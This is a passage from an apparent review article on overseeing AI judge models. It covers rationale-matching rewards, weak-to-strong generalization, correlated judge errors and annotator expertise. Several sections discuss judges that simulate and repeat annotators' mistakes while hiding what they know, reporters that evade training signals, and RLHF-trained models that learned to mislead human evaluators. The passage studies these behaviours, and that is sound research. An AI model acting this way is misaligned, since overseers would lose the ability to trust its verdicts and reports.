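The judge can benefit in this way even if only one person labels each pair. Suppose that on pairs of a certain kind, 80 per cent of annotators would prefer the more accurate answer. A judge that always chooses the more accurate answer matches the label 80 per cent of the time, while one that copies the annotators' mixture, choosing that answer at random in 80 per cent of cases, matches only 68 per cent of the time. Rewarding matches therefore pushes the judge towards the majority view and away from reproducing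 annotators' random slips.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed a similar effect in chess. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and others from players rated up to 1300 or 1500. The researchers then varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable move. With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at roughly the 1500 level.

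The temperature matters because a model that copies its teachers' mixture of moves exactly also copies their blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every teacher is equally likely to supply each example, such a copy can't beat the best of them, since its expected result is the average of theirs. Always choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players usually move sensibly and blunder in different places.

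The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves varied less. A 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They add that their experiments offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Chess programs that learned from winning and losing had beaten the best players years earlier, so these experiments are informative about imitation but provide little evidence about the limits of AI in chess.

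Three of the same researchers extended the idea with Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained the small model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This is possible because the experts' wrong answers differ from one another. If twenty experts name the right birthplace and the other eighty name many different places, the right one is still the most common.

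When annotators choose between two answers, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong answer. If only 40 per cent of annotators can recognise the better answer, a majority of three finds it just 35 per cent of the time. Pooling verdicts therefore helps when most annotators can judge the pair but makes the result worse when most can't, which is the case that matters when models know more than people.

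Pooled reasons differ from a single annotator's because a flaw can get into the Qwen team's merged checklists even if only one person noticed it. If each of three annotators independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 66 per cent of the time. The flaw may still drop out of the checklist if another annotator contradicts the remark. Pooling does not help if noticing the flaw takes knowledge that none of the annotators has.

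Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. They describe two other ways a model can outdo its teachers. It can learn to rely on whoever knows the subject if people write more about what they understand than about what they get wrong, as when lawyers are more likely than others to comment on law. It can also combine facts that no single teacher knew all of. A judge might learn from one annotator's notes that the kidneys clear a drug, and from another's that a certain disease damages the kidneys. It could then spot a dangerous dose that neither annotator would have questioned. But if its training includes that case, the same reward rules apply as before. Pointing out the danger counts as an extra reason if it supports the label and as a wrong verdict if it doesn't.

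### Does predicting people require knowing more than they do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that imitation need not limit ability even when people's mistakes are systematic. He asks whether predicting the next word of all the text on the internet could be harder than the smartest writer's own work. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them, which is easy. Anyone predicting it from left to right sees the product first and has to factorise it, which is far harder for large numbers.

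Something similar can happen in judging. HelpSteer3's annotators could look up a date before deciding which answer was accurate. A judge that works from memory must have learned the date to predict their decision. Training it to predict the decisions of well-informed people could therefore reward it for learning many facts, and across a whole dataset it may need more knowledge than any single annotator has.

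However, a hard task doesn't guarantee that a model will master it. The bigger problem for oversight is that a judge that correctly predicts a mistaken annotator gives a mistaken verdict. Suppose a judge knows the right date and knows that annotators usually miss this error. It gets the most reward by using both facts to predict that they will prefer the wrong answer. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt a ceiling on what the judge knows, but a much weaker reason to expect its verdicts to reflect that knowledge.

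Such a judge would be the kind of "human simulator" that worried Christiano and colleagues, and better labels only partly solve the problem. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that removing errors from the labels stops training from penalizing honesty but doesn't make training favor it.

Rewarding human reasons can give a simulator a further advantage over an honest judge. Under outcome supervision, the two receive the same reward on every correctly labelled pair. Under average precision, the simulator receives more on some of those pairs too. When the annotator chose the right answer but missed the other answer's main flaw, the simulator leaves the flaw out and scores 1.00, while the honest judge puts it first and scores 0.68. But human reasons also help with a more ordinary failure, in which the judge looks only at bulleted lists. For judges that know less than their annotators,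 this benefit probably outweighs the harm, but the balance changes as judges improve.

Designing a training signal that rules out simulation is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals from a contest on the problem, with counterexamples. One proposal was to reward the reporter for answers that are hard to predict or that respond to small changes in the system's internal state. In the counterexample, the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary as required but don't reveal what the system knows. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than reporting the truth, this strategy is too.

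These counterexamples show what could go wrong in the worst case, but not how likely it is to happen with a judge model. Looking for flaws and reporting them may be easier to learn than simulating annotators exactly, because an exact simulation would have to predict which of several flaws a particular sort of person would notice and bother to write down.

Another reply is that a reward can strengthen or weaken only what the judge does during training, and no step is designed to find and delete unrewarded knowledge. Both Alibaba methods also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. After its full training, the judge of the Valencia Inferno answers still mentioned both typing errors, one of them in second place, although it got no reward for either. The researchers picked this one example to illustrate their method, so it shows only that unrewarded remarks can survive training.

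### The reasons that people didn't give

How much harm matching human reasons does depends on the quality of the judge's unmatched reasons. If most are wrong or trivial, a judge improves by learning to drop them. Two of the studies seem to disagree about how many unmatched reasons there are, even though both used the HelpSteer3 comments. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models gave only about 40 per cent of the human reasons, and concluded that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Lai and colleagues concede that strict matching could penalise valid alternative reasoning, but consider this mostly a theoretical problem because strong models rarely depart from R-Align's references.

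Much of the disagreement comes from what the papers counted. Forty per cent of an average checklist is between one and two reasons. R-Align requires only the decisive ones, so a judge that gives the decisive reason and misses three minor ones passes its test but scores 0.25 by the Qwen team's measure. R-Align's rate of spurious correctness also leaves out every pair on which the judge chose the wrong answer, whereas rationale consistency includes those pairs. Even two tests of whether a correct verdict has acceptable reasons can give different results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues put the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons at 12 per cent, less than half the figure from Wang, Wang and colleagues.

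The limit of five reasons in the Qwen team's test explains little of why judges fall short of a perfect score. It rules out a perfect score only when the checklist has six or seven items, and even if every checklist had seven, a judge could still reach 0.71. About three of a top model's five reasons usually earn no credit. Some of these had little chance of matching, because the checklists contain only criticisms and praise for the better answer earns credit only if it implies a fault in the other one. The matching model is also instructed to be strict and favor low scores.

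Other unmatched reasons are wrong. In the conversation about whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotized "Geoffrey Hurd", one answer suggested without evidence that a different minister, Geoffrey Howe, might have called himself mesmerized. The annotators objected to this suggestion. DeepSeek-R1 praised the answer for it and chose the wrong winner, so it deserved its low score for matching none of the human reasons.

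GPT-5 did much better on the same pair. It gave all three human reasons and one unmatched reason, which was that the answer had turned to Howe when the minister called Hurd was Douglas Hurd. The annotator had made a similar point in the remark that the filter removed. GPT-5 listed this reason second, so its average precision would be about 0.81. An unmatched reason can therefore be an error by the model, an omission by the annotators, or a reason that a person gave but the filter removed.

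Few of the unmatched reasons from judges trained with the combined reward are likely to be vague filler. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that 98.7 per cent of such a judge's reasons pointed to specific evidence in the answers. Its rationale consistency was only 0.37, so many of these specific reasons must have failed to match human reasons. People can at least check a specific reason, even if it turns out to be false.

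R-Align's result has a different weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, decided whether each judge's reasons agreed with them, and also ranked as the best judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that Gemini 3 Pro counted as spurious.

| Judge | HelpSteer3, references from human comments | RewardBench 2, references from Gemini alone | PPE-Preference, references from Gemini alone |
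|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.8 | 27.4 | 44.8 |

On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro chose the labelled answer only 63 per cent of the time, about as often as some models with 4 billion parameters. When it chose that answer, its reasons almost always passed the check against the reference reasons. This may be partly because Gemini wrote those references, but that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5 and Claude also did well. All four strong models in the table departed from the references more often when these were based on people's comments than when Gemini had written them alone. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that strong models share reasons with one another that they don't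 share with people.

Lai and colleagues take agreement among strong models as a sign that the reasons are fairly objective. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Often they all saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

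Under a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten open models, which makes them worth 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. HelpSteer3's annotators may share errors to a similar degree, but these experiments measured only models.

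The teams' checks leave the main question open. Lai and colleagues had people compare 53 of a judge's rationales with the references, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with those people's decisions (an F1 score of 0.90). This shows that Gemini can detect whether two rationales agree, but a rationale that disagrees with its reference may still be correct.

The test on 49 critiques comes closer, because Wang, Wang and colleagues decided for themselves whether each one was sound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could compare the critiques with human ones, it disagreed with the researchers in only four cases, so it rejected at most four sound critiques for being unlike the human's. This is the best evidence that omissions by annotators are rare, at least with the judges of 2025. But the test is very small and covers whole critiques rather than individual reasons, and the researchers could recognise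 only flaws that they understood.

A larger audit could settle much of this. Researchers could mix the unmatched reasons from a strong current judge with human reasons, hide who wrote which, and ask specialists whether each reason is true and whether it should change the verdict. About 400 unmatched reasons would be enough to estimate a share of 10 per cent to within three percentage points. Rewards for matching people would do little damage if the specialists found mostly errors and typing mistakes, but if they found many true and decisive flaws, rewarding average precision would teach judges to play down their best observations.

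Researchers could do an easier check with the data they already have. Several people commented on each HelpSteer3 pair, so researchers could score one person's comments against a checklist made from the others'. If people also recover only about 40 per cent of one another's reasons, the best models already agree with people as well as people agree among themselves, and raising the score much higher would mean learning individual annotators' habits. Researchers could also easily have another company's model write and grade R-Align's references, to see whether Gemini 3 Pro keeps its lead. These checks don't need specialists, but they can't show whether an unmatched reason is true.

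## Can a model learn from a weaker teacher's reasoning and surpass it?

Researchers can test whether a judge surpasses its annotators only if they know the right verdict in cases the annotators got wrong. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the annotator on tasks whose correct answers they knew. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels and hid the correct answers from it. The larger model usually did better than its teacher, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. Other researchers have since trained strong models on the written reasoning of weak ones, which is closer to learning from human rationales than training on labels alone.

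### A small model in the annotator's place

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. The weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, shows roughly how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

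Their measure is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 50 per cent of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

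The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Gap recovered with the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | over 20 per cent, and often over 50 for the largest students | nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
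| Chess puzzles | close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40 per cent or more when the models were close in size | higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, especially for larger students |
| Comparing ChatGPT answers | about 10 per cent, and almost never over 20 | 30 to 40 per cent, partly by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

The best variant for the language tasks rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's labels. For the largest students, the training target ended up weighted 25% towards the supervisor's label and 75% towards the student's own answer. In chess, the researchers used a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling examples for the next. This method improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons.

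Those comparisons are the closest of the three to the work of a judge model, because the student learns which of two answers people prefer. But the "correct" labels there were also human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would have predicted the preferences of ChatGPT's annotators as well as if it had trained on their labels, but it wouldn't necessarily have judged answers any better than they did. The 10 per cent figure therefore shows that a small model's labels are a poor substitute for human ones, but it doesn't measure whether a model can surpass people.

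### When the student can predict the mistakes

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake, and its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of students imitating mistakes. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. On all three kinds of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes.

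Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues doubt that it will carry over to human supervision. Their students had no particular practice in predicting small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for them to anticipate, and so easier to imitate.

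They tested an extreme version of this worry by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could imitate its supervisor just by reading. PGR averaged 0.2 per cent, compared with around 20 per cent on the original tasks. The confidence reward raised it only to about 5 per cent, compared with around 80 per cent on the original tasks. This is a worst case, because a judge's prompt doesn't contain an annotator's verdict, but it shows that a strong student does not learn the truth by default when its supervisor's opinion is equally easy to find.

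The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. In another test, the researchers created several sets of labels with the same error rate. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the errors very quickly. Length is a spurious correlation here because it helps predict the label but has nothing to do with the right answer. Annotators who tend to prefer longer answers would create a similar pattern, which a judge could learn just as easily.

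A student that gives biased answers may still retain the information needed to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. Probes on the original model were right 72 per cent of the time. After the model had trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, new probes were right 78 per cent of the time, close to the 82 per cent that the model reached when fine-tuned on correct labels. Burns and colleagues relate this result to Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while representing the intended concept well. However, the probes had to learn from correct labels, which an overseer lacks when nobody can judge the answers.

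Burns and colleagues concede another difference from the real problem, which is that their students may have seen the tasks, or something like them, in pretraining, because people discuss simple science questions online. Nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. To check whether prior exposure explained their results, they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise vision models that had never seen a label. AlexNet was right on 56.6 per cent of images, the larger of two students on 64.2 per cent, and the same student trained with correct labels on 74.9 per cent. That is a PGR of 42 per cent, so a student can surpass its teacher without having seen the answers before. But the task was recognising everyday objects, which people do well.

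### Copying a weaker teacher's working

A written solution gives the student much more information than a label because it shows a method, though it may also contain many mistakes. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write out solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, then fine-tuned larger models to reproduce these solutions word for word. The main student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had 7 billion parameters. One teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 59.0 on 500 test problems, and the other had 0.5 billion and scored 32.2. For comparison, they also included a version of the student trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

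They report "reasoning gap recovered", which is PGR with the reinforcement-learning score as the ceiling. The last column below instead measures progress from the untrained student's score.

| Training of the 7B student | Score on MATH | Gap recovered, starting from the teacher | Gap recovered, starting from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | n/a | 0% |
| All solutions from the 32.2 teacher | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
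| Its correct solutions only | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| All solutions from the 59.0 teacher | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| Its correct solutions only | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| Its wrong solutions only | 70.2 | 53% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 100% | 100% |

Training the student to copy all of the weakest teacher's solutions made it worse, yet by this measure it recovered 41 per cent of the gap. The measure counts the student's entire lead over its teacher as a gain from training, including what the student could already do. By the same formula, the student's score was 58 per cent before training, since (60.2 − 32.2)/(80.2 − 32.2) is 0.58, and fell to 41 per cent afterwards.

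PGR has the same weakness. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without any fine-tuning. A student can outperform its teacher and still do worse than it did before training. It is therefore useful to compare a judge trained on human rationales with the same judge before training, as well as with its annotators.

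The 59.0 teacher, by contrast, was slightly weaker than the student but still raised its score by 11 points. Even the teacher's wrong solutions raised the score by 10. One example helps to explain how. The problem was to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, each contained in the next, that can be made from the numbers 1 to 10. In a sequence of *n* sets, each number can first appear in any of the *n* sets or in none, so there are (*n* + 1)¹⁰ sequences of that length, and the total is 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. A weak teacher set up this sum correctly but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 instead of 5. The untrained student used a wrong method and answered 9. After training on the teacher's solutions to other problems, a student used the right method and made no mistakes.

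Much of what the student learned was probably a way of working through problems. Students scored 71.2 after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and 67.2 after learning from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not. Before this training, the student scored only 14 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so it must have been losing marks for something besides ignorance, perhaps by failing to finish with an answer in the expected form. Training it to copy wrong solutions to maths problems raised its score to 36 per cent, and those solutions can hardly have taught it much biology or chemistry.

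The best results also depended on known answers. The teachers had learned from known answers during reinforcement learning on MATH problems, and Yuan and colleagues then used known answers to select the correct solutions. An overseer who can't tell which answer is right can't select solutions this way.

### Filtering and copying without the answer key

Checking whether a teacher's answers agree with each other can partly replace checking them against correct answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a weak model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough of the answers agreed. They then fine-tuned a strong model on the agreed solutions. With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the student's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, rose from 75.2 to 80.3. In a second stage,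 the partly trained student answered the discarded questions, the researchers applied the same filter, and the final score was 81.5.

The PGR rose from 7 to 121 per cent in the process. The rise is so large partly because the reported figures imply a gap of less than six points between the weak model and the ceiling, so each extra point added about 18 percentage points to the PGR.

Strict filtering also removed difficult questions. On MATH, whose questions are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the average rating fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the filter tightened, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent. Once the filter was tightened beyond a certain point, the student performed worse, although its training labels were more accurate. Filtering for consistency also misses systematic errors, because a teacher that makes the same mistake every time passes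 the filter. If a developer kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed, any mistakes they shared would also remain in the data.

More thorough imitation can be worse for a student that already outperforms its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Feng, Gao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter student write its own solutions and learn to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for each next word. Before this training, the student scored 56.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, and the teacher scored 51.3. Matching the teacher lowered the student's score to roughly 50.

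They then tried to pass on only what the teacher had gained from its own reinforcement learning. For each possible next word, they compared the teacher's probabilities before and after that training:

reward = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If training had doubled the small teacher model's probability of going back to check a result, from 10 to 20 per cent, the student received a reward of log 2 for doing the same. If the teacher had a bad habit that was equally probable before and after its training, the reward for that habit was zero, so the student was not encouraged to copy it. Training with this reward raised the student's score from 56.7 to 63.1. A stronger student, Qwen3-4B, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 with the same teacher, which it had outscored by more than 20 points before this training.

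Both experiments used the same teacher, which makes the contrast between them informative for oversight. The teacher had something to teach a stronger model, but the student benefited only when the researchers separated that lesson from the teacher's other habits. Human annotators have no earlier checkpoint to subtract, though comparing rationales that the same people wrote before and after studying a subject might come closest. Another limitation is that the lesson came from problems with checkable answers.

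A strong model can perform worse just from reading a weaker model's reasoning. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small and a larger model take turns continuing the same chain of reasoning, with the larger one giving the final answer. On its own, the larger model solved 96.9 per cent of 128 maths questions. With a small partner trained to solve problems by itself, it solved 89.8 per cent, the same as the partner's score alone. With a small partner trained to help another model reach the right answer, it solved 96.1 per cent. On logical reasoning questions, the partner trained to help raised the larger model's score from 81.2 to 82.8 per cent. These are small differences on few questions, but they suggest that solving a problem and writing reasoning that helps another model are partly separate abilities.

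### Why would a student surpass its teacher?

One explanation is that the student cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes, and ends up closer to the truth for that reason. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace this idea to Charikar and colleagues (2024), and credit Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) with measuring the gain by the "misfit" between student and teacher. For squared errors it comes down to Pythagoras's theorem. Imagine every rule that the student could learn as a point in a region without dents or holes, with the true rule inside it and the teacher outside. The student settles on the point in the region nearest to the teacher. The angle at that point, between the lines to the teacher and to the truth, is at least 90 degrees, so

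student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where each term is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student differs from the teacher by 4, the student's error is at most 6. Researchers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, which makes the result attractive for oversight. But it holds only if the student's region contains the truth and excludes the teacher's mistakes. A judge that is able to learn "whatever the annotators would say" has the annotators inside its region. Given enough data it can match them exactly, and then both the misfit and the guaranteed gain are zero.

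Moniri and Hassani prove a similar result about noise in a simple linear model. If the teacher has fitted the random noise in its training data too closely, a suitably regularized student can smooth out some of that noise, but if the teacher was already regularized enough, a student of the same kind can't outperform it. A student can therefore correct some of the errors of a badly trained teacher this way, but is unlikely to correct those of a well-trained teacher whose mistakes have other causes.

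Another explanation is complementary knowledge: student and teacher may know different things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the paper's measure of similarity corrects for this. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A pair with the same accuracy that does so on 91 per cent is halfway between chance and complete agreement, and scores 0.5 on the basic version of the measure. Goel and colleagues' version also takes into account which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

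Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This fits the theory, but the measure of difference is symmetric, so it can't show which model had the missing knowledge. The student may have learned facts from its supervisor, or the labels may have prompted it to use facts that only it knew. In the first case, human annotators remain useful as a source of knowledge as long as they know something the model doesn't. In the second, they only need to indicate what kind of judgement they want.

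Most of the recent theory concerns the second situation. Moniri and Hassani study a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A student that already learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher and combine the two. Similarly, a judge might learn from annotators' notes that factual accuracy matters more than tidy formatting, and then use its own knowledge to check dates that the annotators don't know.

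Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this more precise for reward models, although they use small two-layer networks and artificial data. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the possible concepts to a small subspace, and prove that a weak teacher's labels can then guide the student to the right one. The number of training steps depends on the size of that subspace, not the whole space. Under certain conditions, the student also keeps its other abilities, whereas standard fine-tuning can overwrite related ones. But their guarantee on the target task is never better than the teacher's own error, so the strong model's advantages in this theory are that it learns the task efficiently and retains other abilities.

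The same limit appears in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) by Yao, Wang and colleagues. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that a student with no pretraining learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, while a well-pretrained student improves until its squared distance from the truth is at most about

7*δG*/*μ* + 2*φ*²/*μ*²

Here *δ* sets the size of the training steps, *G* bounds the random noise in them, and *μ* measures how strongly the correct solution pulls the student back. *φ* bounds how far the supervisor's mistakes systematically push the student off course. A developer can shrink the first part by taking smaller steps. More data doesn't shrink the second part, but halving the supervisor's bias cuts it to a quarter. The formula gives an upper bound, so the student may do better.

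Yao and colleagues also tested real language models as reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They took 471 snapshots of two models with about 7 billion parameters at different stages of pretraining, and trained a simple final layer on each with labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest snapshots did worse than the supervisor. Later ones overtook it, and then their scores levelled off and fluctuated, much as the theory predicts. The more accurately a linear probe could read the relevant concept from a snapshot, the better that snapshot tended to learn from the weak labels (*R*² of about 0.90 for one model on harmlessness). The plateau is consistent with a limit set by the supervisor's bias, but the experiment didn't test this by varying the bias.

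### From easy cases to hard ones

If systematic errors are the main obstacle, developers could ask annotators to label only the cases they understand, train a judge model on those labels, and hope that it applies the annotators' standards to harder cases. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. Because the labels contain few mistakes, training rarely rewards the judge for copying them, but the judge has to infer how the standards apply to harder cases.

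Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, setting the cut-off for "easy" at ratings between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

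The results were more promising on language tasks. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well, although including harder examples generally helped, even when the total number of examples stayed the same and every label was correct. In preliminary tests that used GPT-4 to rate difficulty, generalization from the easier examples looked very good. However, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, and Burns and colleagues suspect that some of these were easier because they gave more context. The "hard" test set may therefore have contained some easy questions, which would make generalization look better than it was.

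These experiments suggest that a judge trained on pairs that annotators understand may well handle pairs slightly beyond their understanding, but the chess results give little reason to expect it to improve on cases far beyond it. Shi and colleagues' second stage is meant to reach harder cases in steps by letting the student label what its teacher couldn't. This doesn't require an answer key, but any systematic error that the student has already learned can enter the new labels.

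### Do the results apply to human annotators and judge models?

Small models make mistakes mainly because they have limited capacity or too little training. Annotators like those for HelpSteer3 can look things up and often have a relevant degree, so their mistakes are more likely to come from haste, preferences about style, or flaws they never thought to check for. None of the experiments above compares the two kinds of mistake directly.

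Some human errors may be easier for a student to copy than a weak model's errors, and others may be harder. A language model trained on a vast amount of human opinion should find common misconceptions and tastes easy to predict. One annotator's momentary lapse is hard for any model to predict because it is close to random. Weak-to-strong experiments therefore probably overestimate how well human supervision works when annotators share a bias, and may underestimate it when they are careless. Researchers could test this by having people and a small model label the same questions, matching the two sets of labels for accuracy, and training identical students on each. Burns and colleagues suggest a related check, in which third-grade pupils would supervise the strongest current models.

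Training a judge also differs from training a solver. In maths, discarding solutions with wrong answers removes most of the bad reasoning. A right verdict is much easier to guess, so even a perfect filter on verdicts would leave many bad rationales in the training data. Careful step-by-step working is also a large part of solving a maths problem, and a student can copy it from a teacher who makes slips. A judge's rationale is useful mainly for what it claims about the answers, such as that a date is wrong, and if the claim is false, good organisation doesn't help. Li and colleagues' work is a closer parallel than any of the maths results. They fine-tuned judges on annotators' notes, which lowered the smaller judge's score and raised the larger one's.

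Judges have a further difficulty that solvers don't, because the answers they check often come from models much like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51 per cent right, against 41). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

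Human annotators may therefore have an advantage over machine ones that are more accurate overall. If people make different mistakes from models, their reasons could expose flaws that a judge and its policy model both miss. Goel and colleagues compared models only with one another, but they built their measure on one that other researchers had designed to compare image classifiers' mistakes with people's. Applying it to annotators and judge models would require only their verdicts on the same questions with known answers.

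## How much does the annotator's expertise matter?

A developer worried about the annotator ceiling could hire specialists, such as physicians to judge medical answers and engineers to judge code. They may give more accurate verdicts and write sounder reasons, and a judge model trained on their work may perform better. Any of these benefits can appear without the others, and most studies of expertise measure only one.

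### Knowing the answer and having time to check it

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA, the graduate-level science test, to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives human scores on the test's 448 questions. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

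If everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, the experts knew about 53 per cent of the answers and the non-experts about 12 per cent. When annotators compare a right answer with a wrong one, a guess is correct half the time, so the same knowledge would make an expert right about 77 per cent of the time and a non-expert about 56 per cent. Matching one expert would take a majority vote of about 37 such non-experts whose mistakes were independent. These figures are rough, because reading a well-written answer may teach a non-expert something or mislead them. GPQA measured only whether people could find the right answer, not how well they explained it or what a model could learn from their explanations.

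Capable annotators can still fail when they have little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read a model's choice and its argument for it. Another ten evaluators, who studied computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers and compared how well the evaluators judged output from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF.

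| Task, and source of the reward in RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

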